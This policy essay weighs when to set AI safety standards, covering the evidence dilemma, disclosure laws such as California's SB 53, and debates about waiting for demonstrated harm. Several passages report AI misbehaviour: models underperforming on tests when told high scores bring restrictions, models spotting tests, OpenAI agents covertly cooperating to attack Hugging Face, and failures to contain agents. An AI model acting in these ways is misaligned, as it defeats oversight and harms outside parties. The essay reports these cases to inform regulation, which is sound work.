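# Setting AI safety standards without restricting development too early

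## The timing problem and the kinds of standard

An AI safety standard is a voluntary or binding requirement that a developer or an AI system can be checked against. It may require a company to publish its test results, protect a model against theft, or hold back a model that fails a test. Most debate over these standards concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. The companies wrote most of the existing standards for frontier AI themselves. Twelve of them published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.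 A few governments have begun to turn these practices into law, and people disagree about how far and how soon other governments should follow.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The timing problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave the classic statement of it, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms are coming and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge observed that both conditions are rarely met at once. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify steering it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

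*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations could easily list those effects, but by then other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing many of them as well.

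Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would help. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, highlight the related advice to keep several technical options open so that society does not come to depend on one. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money. How much is worth spending depends on how bad the mistakes will be, which is the forecast Collingridge had ruled out. Croy's solution is to treat ignorance as a matter of degree. For example, the electric car was new in 1990, yet people could predict its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car. Frontier AI seems to fall somewhere between these two cases. Researchers can name several of its dangers and have begun to measure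 some of them, but they cannot yet say how large the dangers are.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of the problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the risk of acting early more mildly, saying that measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". It added that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to limit the damage afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the idea as a starting point for state policy. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*,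 written for the United Nations, restated the dilemma, saying that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may get clear evidence only after the chance to use it has passed.

The evidence dilemma differs from Collingridge's dilemma in two ways. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming hard to change, while Bengio and colleagues also worry about rules becoming hard to change. And for Collingridge, delay mainly makes change expensive, whereas in the evidence dilemma serious harm can occur during the wait, even if the technology is still easy to change.

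Evidence about AI risks is slow to arrive for several reasons. Tests before release are poor predictors of how models behave in real use, and models have become better at telling the two apart. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Developers also keep much of what they know private. Legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that mature risk management for AI could take decades. He also argued that firm answers about some dangers may have to wait until systems that clearly pose them exist.

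### A premature rule and a late one

A premature rule binds developers before anyone knows what it should aim at. It imposes costs and may still miss the danger.

The compute threshold, a trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, may turn out to be an example. It is a sensible proxy as long as capability comes mainly from bigger training runs. But developers have since made large gains by letting models do more computation while they work on an answer (inference-time scaling), and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undermine thresholds based on training. A law with a fixed threshold could then miss a dangerous model just below it. So far this is a weakness rather than a demonstrated failure, since more training compute also still produces better models.

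In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes a broader claim about the laws proposed in 2023 and 2024. He writes that it was already clear then that AI might one day help to make biological weapons, but nobody knew what form the risk would take or how to test for it, so a detailed law would probably have produced pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Such a law would have bound Amodei's own company, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat. But in the same essay he calls for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases, because he thinks the risks have now arrived.

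A rule is late if it comes after serious harm, or after it could have changed anything. In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's supposedly secure internal environment. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress then demanded urgent action to prevent a repetition. A rule that Congress wrote in response would be late because it would follow the harm, though nobody can show that an earlier rule on internal testing would have stopped the attack.

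The effects of a late standard are more permanent for biological design tools, which are AI models that work on proteins or genomes. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse; 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological tools. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. A law that required safeguards on such tools tomorrow would cover the next generation but would not affect the copies people already have.

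A single rule can be both too early and too late if it relies on a measure that soon goes out of date and is introduced after the models that mattered most are in circulation.

### Three ways to sort standards

The harm from bad timing depends on the kind of standard. It helps to ask what a proposal requires, what triggers it, and at what stage of a model's life cycle it applies.

The least demanding standard is a disclosure rule, which makes a developer publish or report something without limiting what it may build or release. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is the best-known example. A process rule goes further by requiring steps, such as a risk assessment or a visit from an independent evaluator (an outside body that tests models or checks a developer's safety practices), but it doesn't require a particular result. The most demanding standard requires a developer to demonstrate a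 result through testing. Drug approval in the United States generally works this way, because the manufacturer must run studies that measure a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance.

Standards higher on this ladder take more knowledge to write well. A legislature can require disclosure if it only suspects there is something worth seeing. To require a result, it needs a measure, a pass mark, and a test that predicts what happens outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues point out that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind for AI.

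As for triggers, four are common:

- The use of the system. The EU AI Act relies heavily on risk tiers, legal categories that set duties according to the danger of a system or its use. This suits a tool with one purpose better than a general model that people put to thousands of purposes.
- Training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and no one has to agree on a test of danger, but it is only a proxy.
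- Capability. A capability threshold depends on what a model proves able to do in tests. It tracks the danger most closely and inherits every weakness of the tests. If-then commitments, which tie named safeguards to a named capability, rest on this trigger.
- Company size, usually measured by revenue or staff. It spares small firms and is easy to check, though a small firm can build a dangerous model.

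The last question is at what stage the rule applies. It can govern training, for example by restricting the data that goes into a model. It can govern internal use, when only the developer's own staff and agents have access. This stage has become more important because leading companies use systems internally that are more capable than any they sell. It can also govern release, the most familiar checkpoint. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before the public launch in July 2026, because the US government had asked for time to assess the model. A check at release cannot prevent harm that a model does while it is still inside the company. Finally, a rule can govern end use, in which case it applies to the hospital, bank or laboratory that uses the model.

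### One risk, five rules

Bengio and colleagues summarise the evidence on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, as worrying and incomplete. In one study, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This tested knowledge, but making a weapon also takes equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Uplift studies measure the risk more directly by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early ones found little or no effect, but their samples were small and the models are now out of date. A later study found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially. Even that study used proxy tasks, because testing the real tasks might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention.

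A government acting on this evidence could write very different rules. The wordings below are illustrations and do not come from any statute.

| Demand | Trigger | Stage | How the rule might read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Company size | Release | A developer with revenue above a set sum must publish, with each new model, how it tested for help with biological weapons and what it found. |
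| Process | Training compute | Training | Before a training run above a set number of operations, the developer must screen the data for material on making pathogens more dangerous. |
| Process | Capability | Internal use | Once a model matches expert virologists on a named test, the developer must log all internal use and secure the parameters against theft. |
| Tested result | Capability | Release | If a model matches expert virologists on a named test, the developer may release it only after a trial shows that, with safeguards on, it gives novices no more than a set advantage over internet search. |
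| Process | Use | End use | A firm that offers AI for designing proteins or organisms must verify its customers and screen their requests. |

A legislature could have passed the disclosure rule in 2023 with little risk of getting it badly wrong, but the rule would not have directly stopped anything. The rule on novices addresses the danger itself, but someone has to choose the margin, and the trials that could justify a number are rare, expensive and legally awkward. Bengio and colleagues report that screening training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, and that it works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. However, broader screening also takes more away from medical research.

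The triggers also leave gaps. A specialised biological tool may need far less compute than a frontier model and so fall outside the rule on training data. A university laboratory that publishes such a tool has almost no revenue, so the disclosure rule does not apply to it. Customer checks do not cover a model that someone runs offline.

The wording also has to specify whether restrictions apply when the tests are inconclusive. The internal-use rule in the table applies only once a model has matched the experts, so an unclear result leaves the developer unrestricted. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic each switched on stronger safeguards under their own frameworks as a precaution, without definitive evidence that their new models had crossed the dangerous threshold. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* drew the same distinction between schemes that require safeguards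 when new evidence of risk appears and schemes that require evidence of safety before release. When evidence is as mixed as it is on biological weapons, this choice may matter more than the exact threshold.

### Six positions

Karnofsky noticed that people draw opposite conclusions from the immaturity of AI risk management. Some would hold back AI until the field matures, and others would hold back regulation. These are the two ends of a range of six main positions, and a person can consistently hold more than one.

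1. Governments should rely on existing law and write new binding rules only when someone has demonstrated a harm that it fails to handle.
2. Developers should first have to disclose what they test, what they find and what goes wrong, so that any stricter rules can rest on that evidence.
3. Governments and developers should agree now which capabilities will make which safeguards compulsory, and leave the rest of development alone until a model reaches one of them.
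4. The law should scale its duties to risk, with few or none for most systems and strict ones for the most dangerous systems and uses.
5. Frontier models should need pre-release approval, which means that a developer may release one only if it passes a test, or that an authority can block it.
6. Developers should deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities, a policy known as pacing, until safeguards have caught up.

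## The case for waiting until harm is demonstrated

People who favor waiting usually accept that existing law should apply to AI, but they oppose adding rules on the models themselves before harm is demonstrated. Fraud and negligence are illegal whatever tool someone uses, and hospitals, banks and airlines already answer to regulators. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example in which waiting worked. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that pause trading. The crash did fairly little damage, since the market recovered most of its losses the same day. The case for waiting depends heavily on whether AI's first serious failures will do as little damage.

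### Dean Ball and SB 1047

The most careful version of the argument emerged from the debate over a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest future models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who failed to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of such harms from advanced models.

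Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had explained why the bill was premature in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, in mid-2024. Ball accepted that future models might be dangerous, and would not have been shocked to see proof of it soon. His claim was that a legislature that waited for the proof would still have time to use it. To deny this, he argued, a person has to believe three things at once:

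1. Models will leap from having almost no ability to do harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody will control those models, because developers release them openly or guard them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
3. Governments will remain indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap in capabilities the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that suddenly became useful for hacking could immediately do a great deal of harm.

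He thought a loss of control was unlikely in every scenario. A frontier model costs billions of dollars, and only a fanatic would spend that much and then give away something known to be catastrophic. Developers of closed models can monitor customers and cut off abusers. Getting a model to help with an attack usually requires bypassing its safeguards, which leaves a pattern developers can detect. A hostile state might build a dangerous model of its own, but the threat of a lawsuit from California would not deter it.

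Ball cited the pandemic as evidence that the federal government would not be indifferent, since it took sweeping control of daily life within weeks. He added that if it felt threatened enough, it could use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to seize the leading labs' computers and intellectual property.

On this view, a law would be justified once models gave clear evidence of catastrophic potential. Legislators could then target the most likely risks, and the evidence would probably push Congress to act, which Ball preferred to a state law. This standard is relatively moderate because it requires a demonstrated capability, not a disaster. FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), a commentary from a free-market foundation, sets a far higher bar, arguing that governments should do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm.

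Ball's argument is strong because the three beliefs must all be true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. However, I think he states the third too strongly for his own purposes.

Even a government that takes the risk seriously will be late if it needs more than 6 to 18 months to act, as legislatures usually do. The pandemic is also an awkward precedent, since governments moved quickly only once the virus was spreading, and many of their measures were blunt. Ball's confidence in closed developers now looks less justified too. He was thinking of customers who misuse a model, but in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026).

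Even if waiting is safe, it needs some advantage over acting early. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) offers a political one. Campaigners for early rules have to describe future harm vividly, and officials stop believing them when it does not occur as soon as predicted. Leicht thinks this happened with AI-designed pathogens. Some officials became more alarmed than the evidence justified, and the campaigners lost credibility when studies found limited risk. Early rules are also unpopular because they impose costs immediately and deliver benefits later, if at all. SB 1047 failed and created an organised opposition that will mobilise more quickly next time. Leicht would have spent the effort on building government AI safety institutes, which gain expertise and attract little opposition. He admits that his case is less persuasive if capabilities jump without warning, which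 is also the weakest point in Ball's case.

### Controls on models and the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objects to the controls themselves as well as their timing. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to proposals to license the development of frontier models. It argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service built on it.

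A few companies would keep full access. Their staff could retrain the model, study its internals and use it to build the next one, so their lead would grow. Howard argues that if AI became as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, these companies could become more powerful than any state. Everyone else would have a strong motive to steal the model, which is only a file of numbers, or to gain influence over the board that grants the licences. Enforcement would also be intrusive, because people can train models on the chips they use for computer games. Howard warns that such a regime might be impossible to undo, and sees this as a reason not to rush.

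He would regulate use instead. A person who does harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and, in some cases, pass an audit first. Governments would also secure the facilities and equipment an attack would require, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA.

Howard's argument is weakest where he claims that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI, so a rule for hospitals and banks would not have covered them. If Howard counts running an agent as a use, then the developer is the user and the rule applies to the developer. His argument about power is also much stronger against licensing than against SB 1047, which did not require anyone to get permission to build a model.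 Howard notes that Google's data, chips and data centres already give it a self-reinforcing advantage, so some concentration of power will happen anyway.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. In the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, a podcast from summer 2026, he responded to a statement of 13 July that called for immediate preparation for AI's economic effects. The statement had over 200 signatories, including Nobel laureates and technology executives, according to *We Must Act Now* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. Cochrane complained that his fellow economists had skipped their own method. By that method, someone who wants a regulation should first document a market failure, then show that the regulation would fix it, and consider how regulators themselves might fail. Cochrane saw no documented market failure and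 said that governments could respond to problems "in real time if and when they occur".

He worries most about pre-release approval. A chatbot is a means of communication, so officials who had to approve one would soon be testing what it says about disputed elections. He also distrusts companies that ask for regulation. A firm that has just spent $100 billion on a model that will be useful for about six months has good reason to want rules that keep rivals out.

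Most of Cochrane's evidence concerns jobs, where waiting is easier to defend. Unemployment figures come out every month, and a government can help displaced workers after the fact, but it can do little for the victims of an engineered pathogen. A market failure is also easier to identify in the pathogen case, since a developer would not bear most of the losses from a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how companies in mining, meatpacking, steamboats and early aviation competed by cutting safety and left others to bear the cost until regulation made the companies pay. Their account of aviation conflicts with Cochrane's, which uses the aeroplane as an example of a technology that did not need steering by regulators.

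### Slow diffusion and resilience

The case for waiting assumes there will be enough time to act once harm appears. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods can improve suddenly, but they expect product development and adoption to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers first. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

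Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make organisations cautious and give regulators a chance to see which uses need rules. *AI as Normal Technology* accepts that new high-stakes uses will need regulation as they appear.

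The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply, disputes both the forecast that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and the existence of strict "speed limits" on it. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge a gap in their own argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). They point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything, so slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse.

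To deal with misuse, advocates of waiting rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or phishing, so safeguards inside the model will either block legitimate work or let attackers through. Email filters and secure browsers work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. By contrast, a policy that relies on keeping powerful models in few hands can fail all at once if someone leaks a model or training becomes cheap.

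Computer security offers the best evidence for this view. Automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, they became a core part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Biology looks like a harder case because a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, while a software company can often send out a fix within days.

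They make a different argument about catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's intent on a vast scale. They call this risk "speculative" because further research might show that it is zero, and they compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. They also hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The asteroid comparison is imperfect because observing an asteroid does not make it more dangerous, while some of the most informative observations of AI may come from building and running the systems that people are worried about.

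Resilience also depends on governments doing a lot of ordinary work well, including funding defences, coordinating agencies and passing laws. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the United States has been bad at this, and warn that continued failure could force it into extraordinary measures, including emergency powers, that are more burdensome and less effective. This is in tension with Ball's reassurance, which relied partly on the government's ability to seize a laboratory overnight.

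### When waiting delays the evidence

Casper and colleagues object that evidence about AI does not automatically build up while governments wait, because much of it belongs to companies that have little reason to share it. After Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about recording hazards, because an opponent can use the documents in court. A developer with no duty to investigate may therefore be better off not knowing about hazards, and more so when the government demands proof before acting. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

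Cochrane asked what market failure was holding back research on AI. One answer is that the people with the best information can lose money by publishing it.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it and include disclosure rules. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals that would produce evidence without assuming which risks are real. These include registering frontier models with the government, having outsiders assess them, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Courts could also compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, so a company would gain little from careless paperwork. By their count in February 2025, the United States,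 the United Kingdom and Canada had each fully met only one of the 15, by setting up a government AI institute.

Critics of waiting also suspect the motives of those who call for it. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This is a reason to read such calls carefully, but it does not refute them. Tobacco companies were casting doubt on deaths that had already happened, whereas the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed had not occurred. The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

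One reply is that process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible" compared with the long list of large-scale risks from AI, but it should be compared only with the small part of those risks that registration would remove. They note more convincingly that leading developers had already promised to take some of the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments.

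Another worry is that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This seems right if legislators weigh the evidence fairly, but it will not reassure someone who expects officials to use alarming documents selectively.

Many advocates of waiting accept the main point of this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and also use the phrase "evidence-seeking policies". Howard supports some disclosure too. The objection is stronger against Cochrane and FEE, who offer no comparable way to get information from the companies.

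### How their views have changed

In his 2024 essay, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane concluded that institutions should "detect and remedy problems as they occur". He said much the same in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but softened their opposition to restricting access to powerful AI. In 2025 they rejected nearly all attempts to limit who can obtain it, and that September *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated their general thesis. By May 2026 they thought that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that voluntary evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They still opposed licensing, partly because open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work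 on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example if AI systems recursively improve themselves by building better AI systems.

Ball has gone further towards supporting new rules, and later worked with Ketan Ramakrishnan on a proposal built around disclosure. He had allowed for this in his 2024 essay, writing that a short path to AI with radically new capabilities might well require "a novel policy regime".

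## The case for requiring disclosure first

People who would start with disclosure accept much of the case for waiting, including that nobody yet knows enough to write good limits on frontier models. But they doubt that governments will learn enough by waiting, since a few companies hold most of the evidence. They think the first binding rules should make those companies reveal what they test, what they find and what goes wrong. Meanwhile, they want governments to hire people who can interpret these disclosures, so that legislators can base any later limits on the findings.

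### The California report and the blueprint

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of researchers how California should approach AI instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they wrote in response, endorsed no particular bill but took a broad view of what counts as evidence. It said legislators could rely on modelling, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as well as on harm that has already happened, just as people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

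The report draws most on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which knew more about the dangers than they told the public. It does not accuse AI companies of the same motives, and some who commented on the draft thought the comparison unfair because AI developers already publish safety reports voluntarily. But they publish unevenly. A 2024 index gave major developers average scores of 34% for openness about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

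The California report argues that, with scores that low, companies could disclose much more before giving up much privacy, security or commercial advantage. They already produce much of the information for their own use. But a developer can disclose only what it knows, and it has reasons to present that favourably. The report therefore pairs disclosure with outside checks, an approach it calls "trust but verify". Whistleblowers would get legal protection. So would independent researchers, who risk being banned under some companies' terms of service for testing models. Developers would have to report serious incidents, as airlines and drug companies do.

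Some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and nothing else changes. The report's remedy is to decide in advance how officials will use the information. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, had proposed something similar with co-authors in a 2024 paper on evidence-based AI policy. The paper, quoted in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called for a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible policy responses. A condition could be a capability that a model shows or a demonstrated harm.

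Transformer points out that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. Unlike such a commitment, the blueprint lists candidate responses without binding anyone to them. That makes it easier to agree on, but legislators who accept it can still argue about whether a condition has been met, and then take years to pass a bill. The blueprint does give people a reason to ask anyone who calls for more evidence what evidence would change their mind. Transformer suspects that people who refuse to name any want to prevent regulation altogether.

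### SB 53 in its first year

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote a smaller bill in July 2025 to follow the working group's recommendations (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and it took effect in January 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it was the first of the few state bills aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI to become law.

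Under the law, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer if it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duties concern "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

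| Duty | Who | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | Large frontier developers | Reviewed every year |
| Publish a report on a model's abilities, limits and intended uses | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments and any use of outside evaluators | By the release of a new or substantially changed model |
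| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Send the same office summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and gives the office in writing |

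Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a failure to follow its own framework. Penalizing that failure makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. The fine is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so the law depends heavily on companies' fear of bad publicity.

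Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises this design from a free-market standpoint, because it leaves developers room to experiment while producing the information legislators need to write better rules. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. Late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, which mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects only reports of illegal conduct.

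SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law did not cover the attack, an omission that Wiener called a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The likely reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody can fall outside all of these categories. The public learned of the attack anyway, but a law meant to produce evidence should not rely on incidents becoming public without it.

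The gap partly results from advice in the California report, which recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that officials would not be overwhelmed by trivial reports. It also recommended reviewing the definition often and letting the responsible agency widen it. The July attack is a good reason to do so.

Outsiders still can't easily judge how much officials have learned from the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the state may share them with the legislature and the federal government. The emergency office's first public summary of the reports isn't due until January 2027. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, still consider the law a critical first step.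 They want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen outside evaluation, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. California has since passed laws that the governor's office describes as the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can yet say whether a dedicated office does better than California's emergency service. Illinois's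 SB 315, enacted in 2026, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, concludes that compulsory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Regulating developers instead of models

A disclosure law still has to specify who must disclose. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such a law should cover large AI developers as companies, whatever the properties of any particular model. Dean Ball moved towards this proposal after opposing SB 1047.

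Their main objection is to the compute threshold. Shortly after the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. Compute is also getting harder to count because developers now use models to generate training data. A legislature would have to decide whether to include that compute in the total, and how to treat a training run that fails and restarts or a small model built on a design found using a large one. Each question has several reasonable answers. If states choose different ones, the same model could count as a frontier model in New York but not in California, and companies would have a reason to count their compute in ways that keep them under the threshold.

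A trigger based on yearly spending on AI research and development avoids most of this. The United States already supervises banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for rules on each one. Supervising AI developers as companies also suits the information governments need, because some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might handle research secrets carelessly or fail to notice an employee sabotaging a safety system. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, before there is a finished model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing uncertainty about such risks is arguably the main task of regulation for now.

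The California report raises concerns about triggers based on the developer. Headcount would miss important AI companies with few employees, while revenue could catch a huge firm in another industry that is only trying AI out. A trigger based on AI research spending would be better at excluding such firms than at catching small but important developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its R1 system. Its whole research budget was larger, and a spending trigger would count all of it, but any threshold high enough to spare start-ups will miss some capable developers that spend little. Missing them matters less for a disclosure rule than for a safety limit. New risks will usually show up first at the companies with the most advanced models, so a government can learn a lot from five or ten of them, but it cannot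 prevent misuse by watching only those companies.

SB 53 combines the two approaches, since compute decides who is a frontier developer and revenue decides who has the heavier duties.

### Building capacity before anyone needs it

Information is of little use to a government with nobody to read it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make this half of the argument. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend generously on the ability to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

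1. AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or what risks and benefits they will bring.
3. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

The fourth assumption separates Winter and Bullock from Ball, who in a 2024 essay counted on the government to act quickly once the danger was plain. A government can issue an emergency order in a week, but it can't recruit a team of experts and set up secure laboratories that quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even this is far less than the stakes justify. They would also fund standards to protect models against theft, change the hiring rules that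 keep specialists out of government, and create a reserve of private experts for emergencies.

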